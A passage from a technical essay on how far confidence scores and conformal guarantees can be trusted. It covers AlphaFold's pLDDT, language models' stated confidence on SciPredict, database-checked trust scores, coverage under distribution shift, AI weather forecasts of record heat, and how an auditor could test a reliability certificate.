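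They also needed to know how much of the difference was natural, since a protein's shape varies a little from crystal to crystal. To find out, they used 926 pairs of structures in which the same protein had formed two different kinds of crystal.

| pLDDT | Share of residues | Median error | Residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 86% | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 10% | 1.1 Å | 22% |
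| 70–80 | 2% | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 2% | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two crystals | – | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The score clearly ranks residues in the right order. With a tolerance of 2 Å and a cut-off of 90, the false-pass rate is 10%, about twice the rate at which two crystals of one protein disagree. The miss rate, calculated from the table, is much worse, at about two thirds. About 13% of all residues have a large error, and 8.6% have both a large error and a pLDDT above 90, the band that AlphaFold's users are told to trust most.

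This is mainly because AlphaFold was confident about nearly everything in this sample. In its predictions for human proteins, only 36% of residues are above 90 and 42% are below 70. If the error rates in the table held there, fewer than one large error in ten would be in the top band. (The comparison is rough, because many low-confidence stretches of human proteins have no fixed shape.)

The median is also a poor guide to the worst cases. One in ten residues in the top band is off by more than 2 Å, whereas if errors followed a three-dimensional bell curve with the same median of 0.6 Å, only about one in 100,000 would be. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the typical error and the share of very large errors separately, rather than at a single "plus or minus".

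However, the table is a slightly unfair test of pLDDT because it measures errors after laying the whole prediction over the deposited model. If a domain is tilted, its residues count as wrong even where their surroundings are right. When Terwilliger and colleagues smoothly bent each prediction to remove such distortions, the median difference between the whole predicted and deposited structures fell from 1.0 to 0.4 Å. The same treatment reduced the difference between the pairs of crystals from 0.6 to 0.4 Å. Much of the excess error is therefore in the long-range arrangement, which pLDDT is not designed to estimate.

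Bending raised the average correlation with the maps only to 0.67, and many side chains were still wrong. A side chain is the part of a residue that sticks out from the backbone, and it often binds other molecules. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of side chains differed substantially from the deposited model, and 7% clearly contradicted the experimental data. For pairs of crystals, the figures were 6% and 2%. The residues that matter most to biologists did no better. Of the 733 residues that the original publications mentioned by name, 53 (7%) had side chains that contradicted the data.

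### One score, two users

Crystallographers have found these predictions very useful. A diffraction experiment loses part of the information needed to calculate the density map, and a common way to recover it is to start from a similar structure. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) describes many cases where an AlphaFold prediction was used as the starting structure, including some where every model from the Protein Data Bank had failed. The two main crystallography software packages convert pLDDT into an estimate of the uncertainty in each atom's position, so that less certain parts of the prediction get less weight.

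*Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* (2023) describes a tool that automates the process by alternating between predicting the structure and fitting it to the data. For 102 of the 215 structures mentioned above, automated rebuilding of this kind reached the quality limit that Terwilliger and colleagues set. This limit uses diffraction data held back from the fitting, so a high confidence score alone can't make a wrong model pass.

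A confident error wastes some of a crystallographer's time, but the experiment exposes it, so pLDDT is good enough for choosing starting points. It doesn't certify a binding site, and a chemist who wants to know whether a drug fits into a pocket of the protein has no such check. An error of 1 Å hardly matters when comparing distantly related proteins, as Terwilliger and colleagues point out, but it can change which contacts a drug appears to make. A chemist who goes ahead because of a high pLDDT may not discover the mistake until the laboratory has made and tested the compounds.

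These figures are for the version of AlphaFold available in 2022. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts bound molecules. Its confidence values need separate testing, as do those for complexes of several proteins and for proteins designed from scratch.

The conformal methods described earlier could turn such a test into a guarantee if the calibration counts proteins rather than residues, just as it should count whole fields rather than grid points. With 102 proteins, an issuer could record, for each one, the share of high-confidence residues that are off by more than 2 Å, and take the 93rd smallest share as the limit. A new protein from the same pool would have at least a 90% chance of staying within that limit. The limit wouldn't apply to a designed protein, which doesn't come from that pool.

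### Predicting the result of an experiment

Crystallographers had about two decades of blind prediction contests and a large archive of structures when AlphaFold arrived. There is no comparable record to support confidence in predicted experimental results. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses 405 questions drawn from physics, chemistry and biology papers that appeared after March 2025, too late for the tested models to have learned the answers. Each question describes an experiment and asks for the result as a multiple-choice answer, a short description or a number.

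Fifteen language models without web access answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly. Human experts in the relevant fields answered about 20% correctly. The models and the experts also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the answer, the difficulty of the question, and how feasible it was to work out the result without running the experiment.

The table shows how accuracy varied with some of these ratings when nobody received extra background information. It leaves out ratings with fewer than ten answers.

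| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, feasibility | 3% | 6% | 12% | 27% | 76% |
| Experts, confidence | 12% | 13% | 17% | 29% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2, confidence | – | 8% | – | 24% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, confidence | – | 17% | – | 28% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, confidence | – | – | – | 25% | 26% |
| Qwen 3 235B, confidence | – | – | – | 16% | 17% |

Sehwag and colleagues conclude that the models' accuracy is about 20% regardless of their confidence, while human experts are strongly calibrated. This is true of Qwen, which gave its highest rating to about 312 answers and got 83% of them wrong. But GPT-5.2's more confident answers were right three times as often as its less confident ones. The conclusion also somewhat overstates the experts' calibration, because it relies on their feasibility ratings. Their confidence in their own answers was not much more informative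 than GPT-5.2's.

Even GPT-5.2's result is less useful than it looks, because a user could have got much of the same warning from the question's format. The model's average confidence was 2.8 on numerical questions and 3.9 on multiple-choice ones, which implies that roughly four fifths of its low-confidence answers were to numerical questions. All the models found numerical questions hard.

The numerical questions also show how confidence depends on the tolerance. One asks how far the output of an optical device drifted over 16 minutes, and the accepted range is 7.2 to 8.8 decibels. The original paper gave no uncertainty, so the range is a default of 0.8 decibels either side of the reported value. The question doesn't state this range, so a model has to rate its confidence in an answer of 7 decibels without being given the allowed error.

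The other two ratings weren't much help either. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 23% of the questions it rated fairly easy and 26% of those it rated fairly hard. Its feasibility ratings were a little more useful, with accuracy of 21% at level 2, 31% at level 4 and 25% at level 5.

A researcher who wanted to skip some experiments would do best to ask an expert which results are predictable. Experts gave only 49 questions their top feasibility rating and still got 12 of them wrong, but no model's ratings picked out a sizeable group of questions with close to that accuracy. The models were also more accurate on questions that the experts rated as feasible, so the expert's rating is a better guide to a model's reliability than the model's own. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, but the result is a good reason not to treat "5 out of 5" as a measure of how often such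 answers are right until someone has checked their accuracy.

### Checking the claims against a database

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) describes a trust score based on public databases rather than on a language model's self-assessment. A verifier program picks out the checkable claims in the model's answer, such as a compound's molecular formula, and looks them up. The score is the share of checked claims that pass. If three of four checkable claims agree with the database, the score is 0.75.

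To judge whether such a score can serve as a probability, they use the expected calibration error. This groups answers by their stated probability, finds the gap between the average stated probability and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |share correct in group b − average stated probability in group b|.

Suppose a model gives each of 60 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 48 (80%) are right. It gives each of another 40 answers a 70% chance, and 26 (65%) are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05. Weighted by each group's share of the answers, they give a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

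On 484 held-out answers, the trust score was overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.111. Polat and colleagues used the other half of the data to fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities (Platt scaling), which reduced the error on the 484 answers to 0.060. On 958 answers that had both a trust score and a confidence stated by the model, the trust score's error without scaling was 0.093, compared with 0.139 for the stated confidence.

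A calibration error of 0.060 is an average over groups of answers, not a margin of six percentage points on each answer. The error would be the same if the stated probability were 60 points too high for a tenth of the answers and perfect for the rest. Since 81% of the 484 answers were correct, giving every answer a stated probability of 81% would have produced a calibration error of about zero.

Polat and colleagues also report the Brier score, which is more informative here. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stating 81% for every answer would give 0.81 × 0.19, or about 0.154. The trust score did better, with 0.121 before scaling and 0.111 after, so it separates correct answers from wrong ones to some extent.

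Polat and colleagues also used the verifier to fix mistakes. When a claim failed the check, they gave the model the correct value and asked it to answer again. Among answers that stated a formula, this cut the share of wrong ones from 22% to 4%. The method is less useful for a newly invented compound, which has no entry in the database. The test couldn't measure how well the score works for such compounds, because the correct answers came from the same databases.

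The trust score can also be high because the verifier missed an error. In a test on stored answers, the verifier flagged 92% of the wrong formulas but only 31% of the wrong formation energies, which indicate how stable a material is. The score can also be low when an answer is correct. Of 116 apparent errors in a property called the band gap, 107 were correct experimental values that the verifier had compared with calculated ones, which tend to be lower.

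A trust score of 1.0 covers only the claims that the verifier checked, but a user will probably take it to mean that the final answer is right. Polat and colleagues checked and corrected such claims in 52 tasks whose answers depended on them, such as calculating a compound's molar mass from its formula. This didn't improve the final answers, 83% of which were correct before and 80% after, a difference within the noise. Of 205 audited flags, 203 concerned details that had no bearing on the answer. Accuracy rose to 90% only when they extended the verifier to the final quantity, and most of that gain came from a single model.

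## Whether an average guarantee covers a single case or a changed setting

A conformal interval can keep its promise on average and still fail for the car on the engineer's screen. Suppose her 90% intervals contain the true drag coefficient for 98% of ordinary saloon cars, but for only 50% of cars with an unusual tail. If five sixths of her designs are ordinary, the overall coverage is

5/6 × 98% + 1/6 × 50% = 90%.

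The guarantee holds even though half the intervals for the unusual cars are wrong. She won't notice unless she checks the two groups separately. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give a medical example in which a doctor's 95% intervals are right on average over all patients but wrong for every patient under 25. Bands around whole fields have the same weakness. Stent and Boullé's band works for at least 90% of new flows on average, but the flows it fails on could all be of the roughest kind.

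### A promise for every single input

The engineer would prefer a guarantee that holds at each input x:

P(interval contains y | input is x) ≥ 90% for every x.

Conditional coverage at the 90% level requires that, for any given shape, at least 90% of the data sets that might have been drawn would produce an interval containing the true value. The probability comes from the data used to build the interval, because a simulation gives only one answer for each shape.

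Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can promise this for every possible distribution of the data. As Barber and colleagues restate the result, such a method must produce intervals of infinite average length at almost every input. The only exceptions are inputs that recur exactly with positive probability. The idea of the proof fits in four steps:

1. Take a region around the new shape so small that a random shape falls into it once in 100,000 draws. With 1,000 simulated cars, there is a 99% chance that none of them lies in the region.
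2. Imagine a second world that is identical except that every car in the region has some other drag coefficient, y. As long as no simulated car lies in the region, the data look the same in both worlds, so the method returns the same interval.
3. The method also promises 90% coverage in the second world. Its interval for the new shape must contain y in at least 90% of draws there, and therefore in at least 89% of draws in the first world.
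4. The value y was arbitrary. In the first world, the interval must therefore contain every number, however absurd, at least 89% of the time, which makes its average length infinite.

The theorem applies only to methods that assume nothing about the distribution, so an engineer may fairly object that drag doesn't jump to 5,000 when a mirror moves by a micrometre. If the distribution of answers changes smoothly with the input, some methods have coverage at each input that approaches 90% as the data grow. But the certificate then depends on the smoothness, which someone has to justify, and it holds only in the limit of unlimited data. The smoothness assumption can fail even for cars, because the air flow can change abruptly when the slope of a rear window passes a critical angle.

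*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the mean and the median outcome at a given input, so predicting a less variable quantity doesn't avoid the problem.

### Paying for protection by group

A more modest aim is 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. The engineer can achieve this by calibrating more strictly, so that the overall miss rate stays below 10% × δ. If a group of that size had a miss rate above 10%, its misses alone would exceed 10% × δ of all cases.

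| Smallest group protected | Overall coverage needed | Fewest calibration cases | Width relative to a 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases together | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| One sixth | 98.3% | 59 | 1.5 |
| One tenth | 99% | 99 | 1.6 |
| One hundredth | 99.9% | 999 | 2.0 |

The last column assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. If very large errors are more common than that curve predicts, as they were for AlphaFold, the intervals widen faster. Barber and colleagues prove that a method that protects all groups of a given size, without assumptions about the distribution, cannot give meaningfully narrower intervals on average than this crude approach.

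The intervals widen less if the engineer names the groups in advance. She can calibrate separately on saloons, estates and SUVs, so that each group's interval suits its own errors. This takes more data, because every group needs its own calibration set. With 99 cases for each of five groups, she would need 495 simulated cars, or about 30 million core-hours for simulations like those of Ashton and colleagues.

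Groups can also overlap. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for every group that contains the new case, and use the largest. How much precision this loses depends on how complex the collection of groups is, which they measure by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide up in every possible way. For groups of the form "all shapes within some distance of a given shape", the VC dimension is one more than the number of dimensions in which the shapes vary.

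If the VC dimension of the collection of groups is small compared with the amount of data, the intervals are nearly as narrow as they would be if each group's true error distribution were known. If it is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of data points, the intervals must be essentially as wide as those that protect every group. With 500 simulated cars, a guarantee for "cars similar to this one" adds little width if the cars' shapes vary in only a few parameters. If the shapes vary freely in more than a thousand parameters, the guarantee requires intervals essentially as wide as a guarantee for all groups of that size.

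Coverage by group also helps when the mix of cases changes, because intervals that cover 90% within each group cover 90% overall, whatever the proportions of the groups. In the wave experiment of Raonić and colleagues, two known parameters determine how rough an initial state is, so an issuer could group the states by roughness before making any prediction. A customer with many more rough states than the issuer would still get 90% coverage, as long as those states were like the issuer's rough states.

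Stricter calibration similarly protects against a family of shifts. If no kind of case becomes more than three times as common, the miss rate can at most triple, so an issuer who calibrates at 96.7% can promise 90% under any such shift. Neither approach helps with a kind of case that never occurs in the calibration distribution.

### Keeping the best-looking designs

The engineer's own choices can also create a group with poor coverage. Suppose 300 candidate shapes all have a true drag coefficient of exactly 0.300. Her intervals have equal widths and cover the true value for 90% of the shapes, and the misses fall equally on both sides. About 30 intervals miss, and 15 of those lie entirely below 0.300. These 15 belong to the shapes with the lowest predicted drag, so if she keeps the 15 most promising designs, all of their intervals miss the true value.

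Real designs differ in their true drag, which usually weakens the effect, but choosing the lowest predictions still tends to favour designs whose drag the surrogate underestimates. Choosing the narrowest intervals is also risky, as in the earlier example, where half of the 200 she kept could be wrong. By the argument for groups, the miss rate within a chosen share δ can be as high as 10%/δ.

Selecting designs by a fixed rule, such as "predicted drag below 0.28", is easy to allow for. If the calibration set includes only cars that pass the same rule, the passing cars, old and new, are exchangeable again. Selecting the 15 designs with the lowest predicted drag out of 300 is harder to allow for, because whether a design passes depends on the others in the batch. Simulating the 15 finalists is probably better, since it takes less than a sixth of the computing time needed for a calibration set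 of 99.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

If the engineer knows how the new cases differ from the old ones, she can correct for it. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani, Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès and Aaditya Ramdas introduced weighted conformal prediction, which counts a calibration case more heavily if cases like it are more common in the new setting. The weight of an input x is

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_cal(x),

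where p_new and p_cal are the probability densities of the inputs in the two settings. The weights of the calibration cases and of the new case are then scaled to add up to 1. The user sorts the calibration errors and adds up their weights, starting from the smallest error, until the total reaches 90%. The error at that point sets the interval. The new case's own error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite.

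Suppose 10% of the initial states in the calibration distribution are rough, but half of a customer's are. A smooth state gets the weight 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and a rough one 0.5/0.1 = 5. Suppose also that 90 of 99 calibration cases are smooth and 9 are rough, and every rough case has a larger error than every smooth one. For a new rough state, the 90 smooth cases together carry 50% of the weight, and each rough case carries 5%. Added up from the smallest error, the weights reach 90% at the eighth smallest of the nine rough errors. Without weights, the cutoff would be the 90th smallest error overall, which belongs to a smooth state, and the interval would miss almost every rough one.

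When the old cases contain too little information, the method fails visibly by giving an infinite interval, which a user may prefer to a narrow interval that is wrong. For example, if only 1% of the calibration distribution were rough and one of the 99 cases came from that 1%, a new rough state would carry about a third of the total weight. The other cases would carry only about two thirds, which is less than the required 90%, so the interval would be infinite.

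Weighting corrects only for a change in the inputs and assumes that a given input still has the same correct answer. That assumption fails for the SUVs on which Nerrise and colleagues tested their surrogates, because the new simulations used a different solver and turbulence model. The user must also know the ratio of the two densities, which is usually hard to estimate.

In 2023 the same four statisticians proved a bound for cases where the ratio is unknown:

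coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d_TV(z, zⁱ).

Here z is the whole data set including the new case, and zⁱ is the same data set with the new case and the i-th calibration case swapped. The user chooses weights wᵢ between 0 and 1 without looking at the data, and w̃ᵢ is wᵢ divided by one plus the sum of the weights. The total variation distance, d_TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if someone can always tell them apart. With many equally weighted calibration cases and a distance of 0.05, a 90% interval still has at least 85% coverage. At a distance of 0.9 or more, the bound no longer guarantees any coverage.

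### Fields that drift away from the calibration set

Physical systems that change over time are a hard test for this bound. *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs* (Stiller, Schneider and Hüllermeier, 2026) studies surrogates that predict a system's next state from its current one. The user calibrates on states at one time and applies the surrogate to later states, which follow the same equation but have a different distribution.

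Their first theorem concerns a rod whose starting temperature is a random sum of sine waves. The amplitudes are independent and follow bell curves, and the variance of the n-th is proportional to 1/(1 + n²π²). As heat spreads, the waves fade at different rates, and after a time δ the variance of the n-th wave is multiplied by exp(−2δn²π²). With δ = 0.001, the 10th wave keeps 14% of its variance, while the 30th keeps about one part in 50 million. Someone who could measure every wave could therefore tell the two times apart with certainty, however close they were. This means the two distributions are mutually singular, so their total variation distance is 1 and the bound is useless.

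The theorem rules out guarantees that depend on the two distributions of fields being similar, but it doesn't show that coverage fails. The abstract therefore overstates the theorem when it describes the result as "making exact coverage guarantees impossible". Coverage depends on a single error score per field, and the distribution of that score can stay much the same, or move towards smaller errors, while the fields themselves become perfectly distinguishable. As heat diffuses, for example, the fields become smoother and usually easier to predict. Stiller and colleagues avoid equations that smooth the fields in their synthetic experiments because standard intervals trivially keep their coverage in those cases.

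On a grid, the distance is below 1, but it can grow quickly as the grid becomes finer. Stiller and colleagues work this out for a field that rises at a constant rate c at each of p grid points. If the starting values are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, then

d_TV = 2Φ(√(2p) · |c| · |t₁ − t₂| / 2) − 1,

where t₁ and t₂ are the times of calibration and use, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The table gives the result when the field has risen by 0.1 since calibration and all of the many calibration cases have equal weight.

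| Grid points | Total variation distance | Coverage still guaranteed (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.52 | 38% |
| 400 | 0.84 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | None |

A rise of 0.1 is hard to see at one noisy point. Averaging over many points reduces the noise but not the rise, so a finer grid makes the two times easier to distinguish. The distance approaches 1 exponentially fast.

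Independent noise at every point is an extreme assumption. In most physical fields, neighbouring points have similar values, so extra points add little information. Stiller and colleagues replace p with an "effective dimension" that allows for this. The distance then levels off below 1 when the starting field and the drift are both smooth, but still approaches 1 when the drift is rougher than the field, such as a step halfway along the domain. They recommend predicting on the full grid but calibrating only on a coarse grid or on the region that matters.

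### Exact weights and infinite bands

If the equation is linear and the starting state follows a Gaussian distribution, the user can calculate the weights exactly. Later states are then Gaussian too, with means and covariances that follow from the equation, so the density ratio has a closed form. Stiller and colleagues prove that weighted conformal prediction in this case has its full 90% coverage at every later time.

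However, the bands may be infinite. In the drift example, the weight of a typical new field grows exponentially with the number of grid points, so on a fine enough grid the calibration cases can't supply 90% of the total weight, and the band is infinite. The exact guarantee also doesn't apply to their experiments, because they estimate the means and covariances from data, including a batch of inputs from the new time. They prove a version that allows for the estimation error, but it is too hard to compute without further assumptions.

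The synthetic tests use the equation u_t = a·u_xx + b·u_x + c·u with a negative a, which makes fine ripples grow, like heat flow in reverse. Stiller and colleagues trained a Fourier neural operator on 5,000 trajectories, calibrated it on another 5,000 and tested it on 1,000, using a grid of 48 points. A field counts as covered only if the band contains it at every point. The table shows one of the hardest settings (a = −0.01, b = −0.5, c = 0.5), with calibration only at the start.

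| Time step | Standard conformal | Weights learned by a classifier | Gaussian weights | Infinite bands with Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 90% | 91% | 0% |
| 5 | 88% | 88% | 92% | 1% |
| 10 | 83% | 86% | 99% | 76% |
| 15 | 67% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 6% | 47% | 100% | 100% |

An infinite band always contains the truth, so the 100% in the last two rows means only that the method gave no usable answer. This is still much better than the standard bands, which kept the same width throughout and covered only 6% of fields by the end. An infinite band also serves as a warning, which Dovelos's conformal intervals lacked when they missed all 14 tests outside the training range. At step 10, the method gave a finite band for about a quarter of the fields. Those bands covered roughly 96% of their fields and were on average 1.6 times as wide as the standard ones.

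Results were more useful when the user could recalibrate on data one step old. At step 20 in the same setting, coverage was 59% with the standard method and 93% with Gaussian weights. Of the Gaussian-weighted bands, 12% were infinite and the rest were about 30% wider than the standard bands. In some milder settings, coverage with Gaussian weights fell to 86%. An adaptive method, which widens its bands after each miss and narrows them after each success, reached 32%, though Stiller and colleagues note that 20 steps are too few for it to adapt.

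Coverage can also rise over time. With a = −0.005 and c = −0.5, the coverage of standard intervals calibrated once at the start rose from 91% to 98% because the errors shrank. A user can't tell from the intervals which of these situations she is in.

Stiller and colleagues also tested three sets of measurements: the cooling of heated metal plates, night-time temperatures in Lake Maggiore, and the spread of fluorescent molecules under a microscope. They reversed time in all three to create harder, inverse problems. The Gaussian weights kept coverage near the target on all three. One competing method, which adapts locally, also did so on the lake data.

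These results are encouraging but rest on little independent data. The lake test has only 14 nights, so the measured coverage of a method with true coverage of 90% would have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points at each step. For the plates and the microscope, calibration and testing used the same objects at different times, so the cases are dependent.

The guarantee also requires a linear equation. When Stiller and colleagues added a cubic term, the weighted method still reached its target coverage in some settings but fell to about 50% in one. Turbulent air is strongly nonlinear, so the car engineer can't calculate exact weights for her pressure fields.

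### When a detector can learn to warn

A user who can't correct for a change would at least want to detect it. A large total variation distance helps, because it makes old and new cases easy to tell apart. If the distance between two distributions is d, the best possible detector, given one case that is equally likely to come from either, is right with probability (1 + d)/2. The fine grid that ruins the coverage bound therefore makes the drift easier to detect. But this detector requires both distributions, and a real one is usually built from the old data alone.

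*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examines when learning from old data alone can work. The learner sees only familiar examples, then has to tell familiar from unfamiliar ones in a mixture, with an error rate as close as desired to the best possible. The paper distinguishes two kinds of success. In the stronger kind, the user can state in advance how many examples are enough for every distribution under consideration. In the weaker kind, the number is finite but depends on the unknown distribution.

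| What the user can assume | Learnable with enough examples? | Number of examples known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs occupy separate regions | No | No |
| The regions are at least a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has limited size |
| The regions are separate, and one of the densities is smooth | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has limited size |
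| The regions are separate, and the familiar one is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
| As above, and the familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No |

The first row disproves an earlier conjecture. Separate regions aren't enough because unfamiliar inputs may sit in a tiny gap between two familiar ones, and no finite sample can rule out every such gap.

If the regions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs are more than a known distance τ apart, the detector can accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. When inputs have many dimensions, the training set may have to be very large. If the familiar shapes span ten steps of size τ along each of ten parameters, they could fill ten billion cells, and the detector needs examples near most of the cells where inputs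 often fall.

Garov and Chaudhuri conclude that detection may be less hopeless than earlier theory suggested, and that practical detectors may succeed because real data have helpful properties such as these. That is plausible, but their positive results all require the familiar and unfamiliar inputs to be separate. If a customer has more rough states than the issuer, no single input is unfamiliar, so only a batch of inputs can reveal the change. Some changes, such as a different turbulence model, don't appear in the inputs at all. Even a correct alarm doesn't show that the error has grown. The cooling rod, for example, becomes easier to predict as it moves away from its calibration data.

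### Heat that breaks the record

Weather forecasting offers many tests of prediction on unfamiliar cases, because extreme events keep breaking records and the true values are known within days. Forecasters represent uncertainty with an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts for the same moment. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than every forecast in the leading physics-based ensemble from three and a half days earlier.

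*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with that physics ensemble, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs. It also included a version of the physics ensemble with a standard statistical correction. The comparison covered all land areas in 2022 and defined a record as any temperature above the highest value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour.

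| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Records observed for each one forecast | Improvement in Brier score over the raw physics ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| Physics, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | About 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext2 (AI) | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

The first column of figures covers all lead times, and the other two cover forecasts 72 hours ahead. The AI ensembles assigned about the right probability to records, but records occurred 48% more often than the raw physics ensemble implied. The correction eliminated most of the misses, but the corrected ensemble then forecast too many records.

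This is strong evidence that a learned model can remain calibrated for rare heat. But the figures are averages over the world's land, so they may not hold in a particular region. In part of western Central Africa, WeatherNext2's overall temperature forecasts were worse than those of the physics ensemble.

Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion earlier in 2026. According to Wessel and colleagues' summary, that global study found that AI models underestimate both how often records are broken and by how much, especially for heat. It mainly examined models that give a single forecast. Developers train such models to minimise the squared error, which is smallest on average when the forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30% chance of 40 °C and a 70% chance of 34 °C, the best forecast by this measure is 35.8 °C, which matches neither outcome. ECMWF's high-resolution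 model, HRES, instead computes one possible course of the weather, so it can predict 40 °C.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ranking of forecasting models depends on the scoring method. It compares single forecasts from three AI models (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora) with those from HRES, using 708 starting times in 2022 and records for heat, cold and wind. HRES tended to do best on scores that covered only record-breaking occasions. The AI models generally did better on scores that covered all occasions but gave extra weight to extremes.

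Suppose the record is 35 °C. On Monday the forecast is 34 °C and the temperature reaches 36 °C. On Tuesday the forecast is 36 °C and the temperature reaches 34 °C. A score that counts only days when the record was broken gives a squared error of 4 for Monday and leaves out Tuesday's false alarm, so a forecaster can improve it by always predicting more extreme weather. The weighted squared error that Biegert and colleagues use gives a penalty of 1 for Monday and 3 for Tuesday, which favours cautious forecasts. The AI models mostly lost points for missed records and HRES for false alarms, so the first score suited HRES and the second suited the AI models.

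Both sides concede points. Wessel and colleagues accept that single AI forecasts understate extremes, though they attribute this to the training target rather than to the models' information about the weather. They also report that HRES had a much lower error on records than the average of the physics ensemble. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that their weighted squared error arguably favours AI models trained on squared error.

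Another score first recalibrates every forecast on the test data, so it measures how informative a forecast could be after correction and doesn't count some faults that a user would encounter. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that GraphCast beat HRES on a score of this kind for every variable, type of record and lead time. Some of the evidence for the physics models comes from scoring only events that broke records, which leaves out the models' false alarms. The results for AI ensembles cover only heat, and several earlier studies found that AI models underestimate the peak winds of storms.

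Neither side has tested models very strictly on truly unprecedented weather. A temperature of 38 °C may be a record in London, but a global model's training data include many such days elsewhere, and the model may have learned from them what such a day would be like in London. A record for one place and month can therefore fall within the model's training distribution.

A better test would use AI ensembles and corrected physics ensembles whose forecasts are recorded before the season starts. Evaluators would choose in advance a score that penalises both misses and false alarms, and apply it to heat, cold and wind over several years. They would then sort the events by how far they exceeded anything in the training data, both for that place and for similar places. If the AI models depend on resemblance to past weather, their calibration should worsen faster than that of the physics models as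 the margin grows. If it doesn't, the case for trusting them on unfamiliar weather would be much stronger.

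## How an auditor could test a certificate

An auditor can test a certificate only if the issuer claims an error rate before the test. The dispute over weather models would likewise be easier to settle if both sides chose the score before the season started. Suppose an issuer sells the car engineer a surrogate whose reliability score has a stated AUROC of 0.94, and an auditor measures 0.91 on new shapes. The certificate hasn't failed, because the 0.94 only described an earlier test. If the issuer had instead claimed that fewer than 5% of passed predictions miss the simulated drag coefficient by more than 0.004, a higher rate on new shapes would be evidence against the claim.

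### What to agree on before the first case

The issuer and the auditor have to write down six things:

- the model version, down to the exact weights;
- the score, including the settings of any second network that computes it;
- the cut-off above which a prediction passes;
- the tolerance, and the simulation or measurement that counts as ground truth;
- the population of cases that the claim covers, and a way to draw from it at random;
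- the claimed rate, with a confidence level.

If the issuer can still move the cut-off after seeing the auditor's results, some cut-off will probably look good by luck. The population the auditor samples from matters just as much, because the false-pass rate rises with the share of hard cases. An auditor who drew harder cases than the certificate covers could reject a true claim.

For example, in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, a study of models that predict early mortgage repayment, Xu (2026) registered the time windows, the tolerance and the hypotheses before downloading the loan data, and held back the data from 2016 onwards until the analysis was fixed. The paper's main one-sided test still differs from the registered version, and a reader can discover this only because Xu reports both.

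### Fifty-nine passed predictions

To audit a claimed false-pass rate, the auditor does the following:

1. Draw new inputs at random from the agreed population, after the issuer has handed over the fixed model.
2. Run the surrogate and the score on each input, and keep the predictions that pass.
3. Obtain the ground truth for those predictions.
4. Count how many have an error above the tolerance.

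An auditor doesn't need ground truth for the predictions that the score stops. The score passed about 62% of the wave surrogate's test cases, so an auditor would score about 95 inputs to get 59 passed predictions, and would run simulations only for those 59. To test a claim about the miss rate, the auditor would have to run simulations for stopped predictions too.

The simplest plan accepts the claim only if no passed prediction has a large error. If the true false-pass rate were p, the chance of finding no large errors in n independent cases would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the auditor needs

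(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

The last column of the table applies this to the car simulations of Ashton and colleagues, at about 40 hours each.

| Claimed limit on the false-pass rate | Passed cases needed, with no large errors | Time on 1,536 cores |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 14 weeks |
| 1% | 299 | 16 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | Almost 14 years |

Under this plan, the auditor rarely approves a bad surrogate but often rejects a good one. If the claimed limit is 5% and the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no large errors in 59 cases is 55%, so the issuer fails the audit almost half the time. The auditor can instead test more cases and allow a few large errors, using the binomial calculation given earlier for upper limits.

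| Large errors allowed | Passed cases needed for a 5% limit | Chance that a surrogate with a true rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

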